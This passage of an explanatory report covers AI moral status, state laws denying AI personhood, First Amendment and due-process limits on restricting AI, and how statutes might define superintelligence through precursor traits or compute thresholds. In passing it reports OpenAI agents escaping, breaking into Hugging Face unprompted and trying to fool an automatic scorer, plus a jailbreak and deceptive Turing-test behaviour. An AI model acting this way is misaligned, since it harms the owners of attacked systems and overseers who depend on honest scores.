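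Rost's original problem could also return indirectly. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that uses methods its developer kept secret to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost takes the ruling to mean that a program may inform a sentence but not determine it. That distinction holds only while the judge understands enough to disagree with the program. The outside investigators of OpenAI's escaped agents already had to rely on another OpenAI model. If regulators eventually have to accept one model's assessment of another, they will only be signing off on a decision made by a machine.

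### Whether AI systems have a claim of their own

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Brookings describes several proposed conditions for this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom requires both the capacity for experience and higher abilities such as self-awareness. Others add the ability to live in a community, or to choose goals and reject unjust rules. Moral status may come in degrees, and AI systems could fall somewhere between objects and people.

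The philosopher Robert Long argues for taking the possibility that AI systems have moral status seriously now, because humans have a poor record of compassion towards beings unlike themselves, especially when ignoring them is profitable. Long also thinks that a system that plans, remembers and revises its goals might have moral status even without consciousness.

If an AI system did have moral status, that would mainly limit what authorities could do to it. The American and British bills against superintelligence both provide for destroying such systems. If the system could suffer, or wanted to go on existing, destroying it would be more like an execution than the seizure of illegal goods. Locking up the weights instead would cost little, but they could still be stolen. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

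Moral status would not give an AI system the right to run freely, since governments can quarantine or imprison people, whose moral status nobody doubts. It would not easily give the system a vote either. A company could start a million copies of a model overnight. The all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, has no rule for counting those copies, and if each one counted as an affected party, whoever owned the most chips could win any election.

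The Brookings commentary concludes that spending much money on AI welfare is premature, because its author sees little sign of real agency in AI. In June 2025 he called AI models "inert" and wrote that they do only what people tell them to do. That claim is harder to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face a year later, because nobody had told the agents to attack. But he had already allowed that a system might pursue a given goal in unexpected ways, as the agents did when they tried to fool an automatic scorer.

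A stronger reason for doubt is that companies train language models on human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings. A model would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Its denials are equally weak evidence, because a company can train it to make them. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman also warns against treating anything that behaves socially as a moral agent. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he adds that comparing AI systems to enslaved people risks trivialising what the struggle for human rights achieved.

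### Metzinger's moratorium

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger would rather prevent machine experience than decide what rights it brings. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021) he proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious experience in machines or knowingly risks it. His main fear is that people could create suffering without recognising it and then copy it on an enormous scale. If a conscious machine is never created, it can neither suffer nor object to not being created.

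The moratorium would restrict experience, not thinking, so a laboratory could in principle keep building better reasoners as long as they felt nothing. But nobody knows how to guarantee that. The moratorium might stop much of the work on frontier models if experience comes from processing information in certain ways, as many scientists think, but it would hardly affect that work if experience requires a living body, as Searle thought. So a legislator would have to favour one theory of consciousness to write the rule. The word "knowingly" also gives developers a reason not to investigate whether their systems feel anything.

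Metzinger's proposal would prevent happy machine minds as well as miserable ones. That is a loss for anyone who thinks creating happy beings makes the world better. It matters much less to people who think preventing suffering comes first. They can also point out that a moratorium can end, whereas nobody can undo suffering that has already happened.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some US states have ruled out legal rights for AI in advance. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies from recognising AI, plants or bodies of water as legal persons. A 2025 Ohio bill would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient" and barring them from marrying, owning property or running companies. Missouri legislators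 have proposed something similar.

A legislature has the power to decide who counts as a legal person. Chesterman notes that the law already recognises companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. States could add AI systems but are not obliged to, and he thinks they should not for now. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Refusing personhood keeps responsibility with people and companies that can pay.

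Whether a system feels anything is a question of fact that no legislature can settle by voting. English common law once treated a husband and wife as one person, the husband, but the wife still had her own mind. The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah deal only with legal status, while the Ohio bill makes a claim about experience by calling AI "nonsentient". A court could read that word as only an instruction about how to treat AI under state law, but the word might also lead judges to ignore new evidence.

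States could protect AI systems without making them legal persons, just as they punish cruelty to animals that have no legal personhood. Idaho could forbid cruel treatment of AI systems without repealing its law that denies them personhood.

### What could change people's minds

Long suggests looking inside AI systems for the kinds of computation that scientists associate with consciousness in humans and animals. Finding them should sway sceptics who think experience depends on how a system processes information, but not those who think only living things can have experiences. The latter would need a reason to abandon their theory, and no test of a machine's behaviour is likely to provide one.

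The Brookings commentary expects behaviour to be the only practical evidence, and it finds no system that forms its own purposes. Examples of systems choosing lasting goals that nobody had given them or trained into them should therefore weaken its case for scepticism.

People who believe AI systems may have feelings should also be ready to change their minds. Researchers can alter a model's internal workings and see whether its descriptions of its own state change to match. If they repeatedly failed to match, the descriptions would be poor evidence of experience, although the system might still have experiences it could not report.

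Legislators and AI welfare advocates can agree on a law without agreeing about consciousness. Chesterman would make people responsible for overseeing AI systems and require them to set money aside to cover any harm. A state that did this could also deny AI personhood, drop any claim about sentience, and require developers to store retired models instead of deleting them. That would keep liability with people, as legislators want, and give advocates a chance to correct a mistake if the evidence changed.

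## Whether constitutions let the state restrict machine thinking

A legislature may decide whether an AI system counts as a legal person, but it has much less freedom to restrict the people who build and use the system. No US court has recognised an AI system's right to think or speak. Constitutional disputes about machine cognition are therefore mainly about the rights of people and companies, such as an engineer's right to publish an algorithm, a company's right to offer a model, and a user's right to read the model's output.

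In 1983 a US federal appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not a person, and added that Blackie could in any case speak for himself, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Dobson Santiago points out in *The Listener's First Amendment* that the court left open whether someone who wanted to hear the cat had a claim. Companies are not human either, but courts protect their speech because companies are made up of people with rights of their own, and an AI model is not.

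A proposed amendment in Minnesota would explicitly deny free-speech rights to AI. It might change little, because no state can take away the federal constitutional rights of the people who develop and use AI. A lawyer for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Minnesota considers banning free speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*, calls AI "an expressive tool" whose developers and users keep their own rights.

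The First Amendment's protection of free speech binds governments, not companies, so OpenAI can refuse a biologist access to its strongest models without raising a constitutional question. But in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private businesses in order to suppress speech. The NSA's request for a pause in cryptography research complies with that rule only if the companies were free to decline, and outsiders can't tell whether they were.

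### How much the government must prove

US courts require stronger justification for some restrictions than for others. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies the main tests to two proposals, licences for releasing models and secrecy for AI research. Mark and Scher both favour strong restrictions, and Scher co-wrote the draft treaty against superintelligence, which makes their warnings about legal obstacles more credible.

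| Restriction | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| An order that stops a particular publication | Publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" |
| A licence that people need before they may speak | Clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a good reason for any refusal |
| A law that singles out speech for its subject or viewpoint | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest (strict scrutiny) |
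| A law that burdens speech whatever its content | The law is substantially related to an important interest (intermediate scrutiny) |
| A law that regulates business and not speech | The law is rationally related to a legitimate interest |

The outcome of a case often depends on which test in the table the judge applies. Governments rarely win under the first test or strict scrutiny, and they almost always win under the last test.

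### Algorithms and weights

The law on software comes largely from the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption programs as munitions. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. According to Lawfare, the State Department refused permission for both his academic paper and the source code, the version of a program that people write and read. A district court held in 1996 that both were speech and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction that stops expression before it happens. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

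Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his students. Ruling in his case in 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also told judges to consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. That second point has helped governments in later cases. Mark and Scher describe courts upholding restrictions on nuclear simulation software and on files for printing guns. The judges disagreed about whether software is speech, but each time they found the government's interest in controlling its function strong enough to justify the restriction.

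On this reasoning, the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. Weights are different because they can be a trillion numbers long, and people don't read them to learn what an author thinks. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the translated version of a program that a machine runs, and they read the 1999 decision as leaving object code unprotected. If they are right, a government could more easily stop a company from publishing its weights than stop a researcher from publishing the method that produced them.

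Others want broader protection. The digital rights group EFF, which fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) compares AI companies to editors. The Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection of posts as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), and Barthold considers an AI company's choices about training data, objectives and guardrails expression too.

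The editorial argument is strong when a state tries to influence a model's opinions. xAI made that complaint about Colorado's AI Act, which it said would force its chatbot Grok to promote the state's views on racial justice, according to Baker Botts' *xAI sues to enjoin Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date*. The argument is much weaker against a limit on training computation, which applies equally to all models regardless of the opinions they express.

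### Outputs and the people who read them

The best-known ruling on chatbot output came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a Character Technologies chatbot, and his mother sued. The company argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot produced. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's words as speech at that stage. She let claims about defective design and failure to warn go ahead. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

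Dobson Santiago thinks the judge should have asked about the machine's audience instead of the machine. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. The Americans who wanted to read it had rights under the US Constitution, even if the foreign governments that sent it did not. A chatbot's user could likewise have a claim even though the chatbot has none. Mark and Scher reach a similar result by treating the user as a speaker rather than a listener. They argue that someone who uses a model to write a leaflet is speaking through it, just as a company speaks through an advertisement it pays for.

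But if readers' rights protected everything a product put into words, almost any rule about chatbots would be unconstitutional. Dobson Santiago would therefore protect the ideas a system communicates but not its functional design, and admits that the two often overlap. For example, a chatbot built to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative messages is defective because of what the messages say.

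Readers' rights also protect agents less than chatbots. A student who asks a chatbot about a chemical reaction receives information, but nobody does when an agent breaks into a server, and nobody may ever read the reasoning behind the break-in. The machine cognition that most worries safety researchers therefore probably gets the least protection from the First Amendment.

Other cases haven't settled whether AI output is speech either. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT falsely called him an embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law, including the First Amendment rule that public figures must prove fault. A widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University is now contesting OpenAI's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

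xAI has also challenged a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, but found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, MLex (2026) reports. The Institute for Law & AI notes that he examined the law more closely than courts usually examine disclosure rules. xAI appealed, and Swift (2026) notes that no constitutional challenge to a state law on AI transparency had reached a federal appeals court before. A win for xAI could endanger the laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers publish safety frameworks, since those laws also compel a company to speak.

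Minnesota went further and banned a capability. Since August 2026 the state has fined companies $500,000 per violation for offering AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from clothed photographs. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI's free-speech argument was right, and xAI appealed. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes him as writing that the ban was "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology", which suggests some sympathy for laws that ban one harmful capability.

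### Licensing speech

Courts distrust prior restraint because the public never sees what the government suppressed and so can't judge whether the government was right. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing a history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court allowed publication, even though the history was classified, because the government had not justified stopping it.

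Licensing is easier to defend because it allows speech that meets a known standard. Mark and Scher think a licence for releasing models could survive a constitutional challenge if it had the safeguards that courts have required of film censors: clear criteria, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal.

The tests behind the licence could still raise constitutional problems. A court might apply strict scrutiny to a test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen, because the result depends on the content of the model's answers. A test of whether it can hack a server measures what the model does instead. Mark and Scher find some reassurance in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof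 that the groups were about to attack.

*Holder* helps the government less than it seems to, because the ban applied only to people who worked with the groups, and anyone else could still speak in their favour. A company that releases a model offers it to millions of people with no connection to terrorism. The government would do better to rely on a specific danger, and Mark and Scher expect judges to find arguments about biological weapons more convincing than arguments about loss of control.

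### Knowledge that is secret from its creation

US law already treats one kind of research as secret before any official has seen it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and some data on nuclear materials. The data stay secret until officials declassify them, so even a private citizen who worked out a new bomb design without government help could not freely share it.

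The rule has faced one serious test in court. In 1979 a magazine called *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication at the government's request. He reasoned that free speech can't extend to information destructive enough to end the right to life. While the magazine was appealing, another newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

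Congress could write a similar law for AI research, but Mark and Scher think it would be hard to enforce against people who wanted to publish. Everybody knew what a hydrogen bomb could do when the government sued *The Progressive*, but AI had not demonstrated comparable destruction when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025. The break-ins of 2026 strengthen the government's case a little, but they came from models in operation. A judge would still need evidence that publishing a training method would surely and immediately cause grave harm.

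The breadth of AI research is another obstacle. A bomb design has few uses besides making a bomb, whereas a better way to train a model could also help with translation or drug discovery. A law that made every such method secret would affect university courses and thousands of harmless projects. Nuclear secrecy is also easier to maintain because a bomb needs rare materials, while AI research can begin on a personal computer.

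Scientists can keep dangerous findings secret without a law. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues withheld results that could have helped Germany, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, rejected graphite, and relied on heavy water, which they never got enough of. AI companies that voluntarily hide a dangerous method raise no First Amendment problem, but the method stays secret only as long as their staff and rivals cooperate.

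### The limits on agencies

A restriction can be compatible with free speech and still be illegal because the body that imposed it lacked the authority to do so. US agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made judges stricter about this limit.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. It held that, under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended the 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

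Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can license frontier models or classify AI research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but can't enforce them. The Defense Production Act is meant to secure supplies, so it is a poor basis for keeping a product off the market. It is also unclear whether existing law authorizes the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, because the export law Congress wrote in 2018 doesn't mention commercial chatbots.

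Congress could solve this with a clear statute, but the new agency might then be too slow. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take 90 more. If the agency wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies, it needs separate approval, and Mark and Scher list steps for getting it that total 268 days. A company could release several models in the meantime.

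Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these steps. Agencies already have an exception for urgent cases, and a 2012 government survey found that they issued about a third of their rules without asking for comments first. But judges read the exception narrowly, and one struck down the COVID-19 mask rule for public transport partly because the agency had misused the exception. A full exemption would take away one of the few ways small companies and outside researchers can influence a rule before it takes effect. A better compromise would let an agency issue a temporary rule at once and take comments while it is in force.

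### Due process for a company whose model is stopped

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking anyone's property without due process, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. Due process usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts weigh the owner's loss, the risk that the government has made a mistake, and the burden extra safeguards would place on it.

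A company must first show that it has something to lose. In a 1972 case about a lecturer whose university had not renewed his one-year contract, the Supreme Court held that hoping for a benefit isn't enough. A developer waiting for its first licence therefore has a weak claim, while one that already holds a licence has a much stronger one. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. Mark and Scher infer that an AI company would normally deserve a hearing before a regulator withdrew its licence.

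The rule is looser in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize food the city considered rotten from a cold-storage company without a hearing first, because waiting could have made people ill and the owner could sue afterwards.

The order against Anthropic's models shows how far an official might stretch that exception. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026). That deadline would be defensible if attackers were already using the jailbreak. But the exception depends on a fair hearing afterward, and the department lifted its controls before any court had ruled on them. The export law also exempts the department from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a company challenging such an order would have to rely mostly on the Constitution.

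Anthropic might also have argued that the government had singled it out. In 2000 the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue her village for demanding a 33-foot strip of her land in return for a water connection when it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. An AI company could make a similar claim if officials stopped its model and left equally capable ones on sale. Mark and Scher think such claims will rarely succeed, because the government needs only a rational reason for treating companies differently. They leave open whether the government would owe a company compensation for stopping a model it had spent a fortune developing.

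### Freedom of thought

International law protects thought more strongly than speech. Under Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have joined, states may limit how people act on their beliefs but may never limit what they think, even in a national emergency. The right belongs to humans, so it does not cover machine cognition directly.

Freedom of thought could protect people who think with machines. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's mind if he relies on it as others rely on memory. Someone who does much of their reasoning with a chatbot might say the same of the model. If courts accepted that argument, the state could never limit what a model helps a person work out, including the design of a nerve agent. Judges are more likely to apply Article 19 of the International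 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek and receive information but allows restrictions that are necessary for purposes such as national security.

Freedom of thought is a better argument against surveilling users than against restricting the model. A UN expert, Ahmed Shaheed, wrote in 2021 that the right includes not having to reveal one's thoughts. People tell chatbots about their doubts, illnesses and political views, so a government that read everyone's conversations to enforce a ban on one topic would come closer to violating this right than one that switched the model off.

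### Proportionality in Europe

European courts sort restrictions into fewer categories than US courts do. They ask whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve it, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies this test to free expression, scientific research and the freedom to run a business.

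The test allows restrictions even when the dangers are uncertain. Germany's constitution guarantees free research, but in 2010 the country's Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, partly because scientists could not yet judge the long-term effects. European law also restricts licensing less. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas.

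European law also limits the state's power to enforce secrecy. In the 1980s, British courts stopped newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1991 that this was acceptable at first, but not after the book had gone on sale in the United States, because there was little point in protecting a secret that everyone could read. Officials gave up on their case against *The Progressive* for a similar reason.

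### A training ban, a release licence and a forbidden topic

If Congress banned training above a compute threshold, as in the pause Sanders and Casar propose, the ban would probably survive a constitutional challenge in the United States. Training is closer to running an experiment than to publishing a paper, and the threshold applies regardless of what the model might say. Mark and Scher warn that courts could treat an outright moratorium as a prior restraint if they decide that the First Amendment protects model development. Even so, the government could cite the TikTok case of January 2025, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned an app with about 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data, not about what people posted. A European court would ask whether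 licensing could achieve the same protection, so a temporary ban would be much safer there than a permanent one.

A release licence is the easiest of the three to defend. It needs a statute, since no agency can create it alone and the president's June 2026 order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. The statute should require published tests, short deadlines, written reasons and quick access to a judge. It should also limit the tests to dangerous abilities, because a regulator that refused a licence over a model's political opinions would deserve to lose in court. These features would also satisfy most of the European test.

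A ban on a single research topic, such as codebreaking, is the hardest kind of restriction to justify. A rule against using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption singles out a subject, so a US court could well apply strict scrutiny. The government has a compelling interest in protecting banks and hospitals, but the rule would have to be narrow enough to exempt the security engineers who test their systems. A rule against publishing would face the even stricter test from the Pentagon Papers case. A ban on publishing a working attack on a code that banks still use might meet that test, but a ban on publishing a general advance in mathematics would not. The government's case for either rule would fail once somebody abroad published the same result.

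Security clearances, which the NSA is considering for people who do sensitive work on codes, would avoid much of this difficulty. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's profits from a book he had published without the review he had agreed to. A researcher who accepts a clearance likewise gives up some freedom to publish, but a mathematician who finds the same weakness alone, with a model running on her own computer, has made no such agreement.

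## Whether a law can define the thinking it restricts

A ban on dangerous machine cognition needs a limit that developers can identify before starting work and courts can apply afterwards. Speed limits meet both conditions because drivers have speedometers and the police have radar. Cognition has no agreed unit, so no instrument can measure whether a model exceeds a legal limit on it. Legislators have to measure something else, and so far they have tried a system's abilities, the computation used to train it, and what people do with it.

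US courts require laws that carry prison sentences to give fair warning of what they punish. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that gave longer sentences to repeat offenders whose earlier crimes posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had no reliable way to tell which crimes those were. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act carries sentences of up to 20 years, so defendants would probably challenge its definitions on the same grounds.

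### Defining superintelligence by ability

The ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" is too loose for a statute. According to Roll Call, President Trump said in September 2026 that he would use the word for AI in general because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

The Act includes its own definition, which a system can meet in either of two ways. One, according to Stan, is to exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the other as having "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity".

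To apply the word "most", a court would have to count tasks, and the result would depend on how it divided them up. Models may already outperform humans at most tasks if each school subject counts as one, but they may not if the list includes every job that involves months of dealing with colleagues and customers. The result would also depend on which humans a system is compared with, since a model can be better at law than the average adult and still be worse than a good barrister.

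Ganglani (2026) argued in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that no model on the market met the definition, partly because the best ones still failed tasks that a competent intern could do. Those failures are weak evidence, because a system can fail some of an intern's tasks and still beat people at most tasks.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, includes a reference to AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in its definition of superintelligence, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Operating time is easy to measure, but even a thermostat runs unattended for years, so a court would still have to judge how difficult the system's work was.

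Small changes in wording can decide whether a product is legal. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, their summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios reports that OpenAI released Astra the same day, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so if the announced wording had been law, Brockman would have come close to admitting to a crime. In the bill Sanders and Casar introduced 20 days later, that part of the definition covers only systems that exceed human performance.

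The part about destroying humanity has a different defect. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that regulation has to act before the harm, while a definition based on extinction describes the harm itself. Prosecutors could not wait for proof, so a trial would depend on experts' predictions. Ganglani adds that a narrow system might meet the definition if it could design a pathogen. Covering such a system makes sense, but a company planning to train a biology model would struggle to know whether doing so would be a crime.

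### The precursor traits

The lawyer's essay recommends copying nuclear treaties, which succeeded by banning concrete precursors. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. The Act similarly tries to ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The Act lists six of these characteristics, and Reason and Roll Call together describe five.

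| Precursor trait | Evidence by late 2026 | Do frontier models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI | Probably, though "greatly" is open to argument |
| Hacking into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | OpenAI reserves some life-science capabilities for vetted experts | Depends on what help a weapon-maker could get elsewhere |
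| Deceiving humans | GPT-4.5 persuaded most interrogators in a Turing test that it was human | Yes, if following an instruction to pretend counts |
| Modifying its own functions | Coding agents can rewrite software, including the tools they run on | Depends on whether "functions" means the weights or the software around them |

One trait is enough to make a system illegal, so the table largely supports Reason's complaint that the Act would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors have hardly denied this, since they cited what today's models can do as a reason to act. Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI is consistent with outlawing those models if he meant that weaker and more specialised systems would stay legal.

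This reading would undermine the bill's plan for the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to grant charters for advanced AI once the temporary pause ends. If nearly every advanced model has a forbidden trait, the department will have almost nothing to charter, and the pause will effectively be permanent. The department could supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, but nobody knows how to build a model that writes fluently and can't write a lie.

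Supporters answer the complaint about vagueness by comparing the ban to existing laws. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to Congress, paraphrases the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as saying that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that it may be too late to act once anyone can prove a system is superintelligent. Both points are fair. Courts decide every day whether a driver took reasonable care, but they have a century of crashes to compare, and the usual penalty for a careless driver is damages rather than 20 years in prison.

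Numbers would make the traits clearer. "Uplift", for example, could mean how much better a novice does at planning a weapon with the model than with a search engine, and the law could set a maximum. But a precise rule is easier to evade. The 1994 US assault weapons ban covered semi-automatic rifles that took a detachable magazine and had at least two features from a short list, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed the features and kept selling very similar rifles. An AI company could likewise train a model to score just under a published limit.

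### Defining a model by its training computation

A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments, because a developer can estimate the computation before buying a single chip. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight for every word fragment is usually written as

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments). Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which makes six.

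Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, which the Sanders and Casar pause also uses, but below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. The model's developer would therefore have extra duties under EU law but none under the state laws.

An inspector can check the figure against the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that speed. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would need about 100 days to train this model, and the inspector could use the owner's purchase records and electricity bills to judge whether that was plausible.

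The formula leaves some room for dispute. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used a tenth of them, the total would drop to 3.6 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. Lawmakers also have to specify which work counts as training. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Courts regularly handle similar disputes over tax accounts.

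The more serious problem is that computation is only a rough guide to ability. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, by outside estimates. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are much better at mathematics than the original GPT-4, yet a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover GPT-4 but not the two newer models.

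Legislators have tended to set thresholds for the models they expect next. Fortune (2024) reported that, as of July 2024, no model had reached the threshold in a safety bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. Wiener said the bill was about very powerful models that, as far as anyone knew, did not exist yet. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

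Better training methods make the problem worse over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model after two years with a ninth of the computation, or 4 × 10^24 operations, which is under both lines. At the fastest rate, the developer would need only 10^22 operations. A developer could get the same ability without crossing the EU's line after about 14 months at the slowest rate, and after less than four months at the fastest.

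### Thinking longer after training

A training threshold also ignores how long a model thinks after training. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better with more steps because they can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Users can also run many copies of a model on the same problem and keep the best result.

Each token a model writes takes about 2N operations. For the 400-billion-parameter model that is 8 × 10^11, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 8 × 10^14. If an attacker runs 10,000 copies and each works through ten million tokens, the attacker gets 100 million times as much thinking as the short answer took, but uses only about 8 × 10^22 operations, roughly 0.2% of the original training run. The model's status under a training threshold stays the same, because C has not changed.

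Legislators could limit the total computation spent on inference, but that total would mostly reflect a model's popularity. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day for recipes and homework, the same model would perform 8 × 10^23 operations daily, ten times as many as in the attack. A limit on each task would be better targeted, but a user could divide one task among several accounts or providers.

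Barnett is more hopeful about controlling dangerous reasoning that needs a lot of hardware, since it may be feasible only in large data centres that a treaty would already monitor. For models that are dangerous on a few chips, Barnett suggests either detecting forbidden work, such as weapons development or AI research, or verifying that the chips run only approved models. A regulator who looks for forbidden work is regulating the purpose of a machine's thinking instead of measuring the amount.

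### Defining what people may do

Courts are most familiar with rules about conduct. A hacking law applies whether the intruder uses a small model or Astra, and it doesn't restrict anyone else's models. It requires no definition of superintelligence, and it doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper.

But such a law usually applies only after somebody has acted. A company could train a model able to shut down a power grid, store it insecurely and break no law until a thief used it. Conduct rules also work poorly when no human chose the act, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The purpose of a request can also be hard to tell. A request to fix flaws in code, as in the dispute over Fable, may come from a security engineer or from an attacker looking for a way in.

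Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants rules about harm that apply earlier. According to Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, he thinks the law need not define superintelligence. He would instead require developers to demonstrate that a system will not cause particular harms, such as teaching terrorists dangerous skills. If developers had to do this before release, the rule would no longer come too late. But they would have to show how a system would behave in untested situations, which brings back the difficulty of measuring ability. The rule would also cover only the harms legislators had thought of.

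Automated AI research is especially hard to define as conduct. ControlAI's draft bill for Britain would make it a crime, and Casar wants to ban recursive self-improvement. Ganglani points out that self-improvement comes in degrees, and that automated hyperparameter search is already a weak form of it. In such a search, which students run overnight for coursework, a program tries many training settings and keeps the ones that work best.

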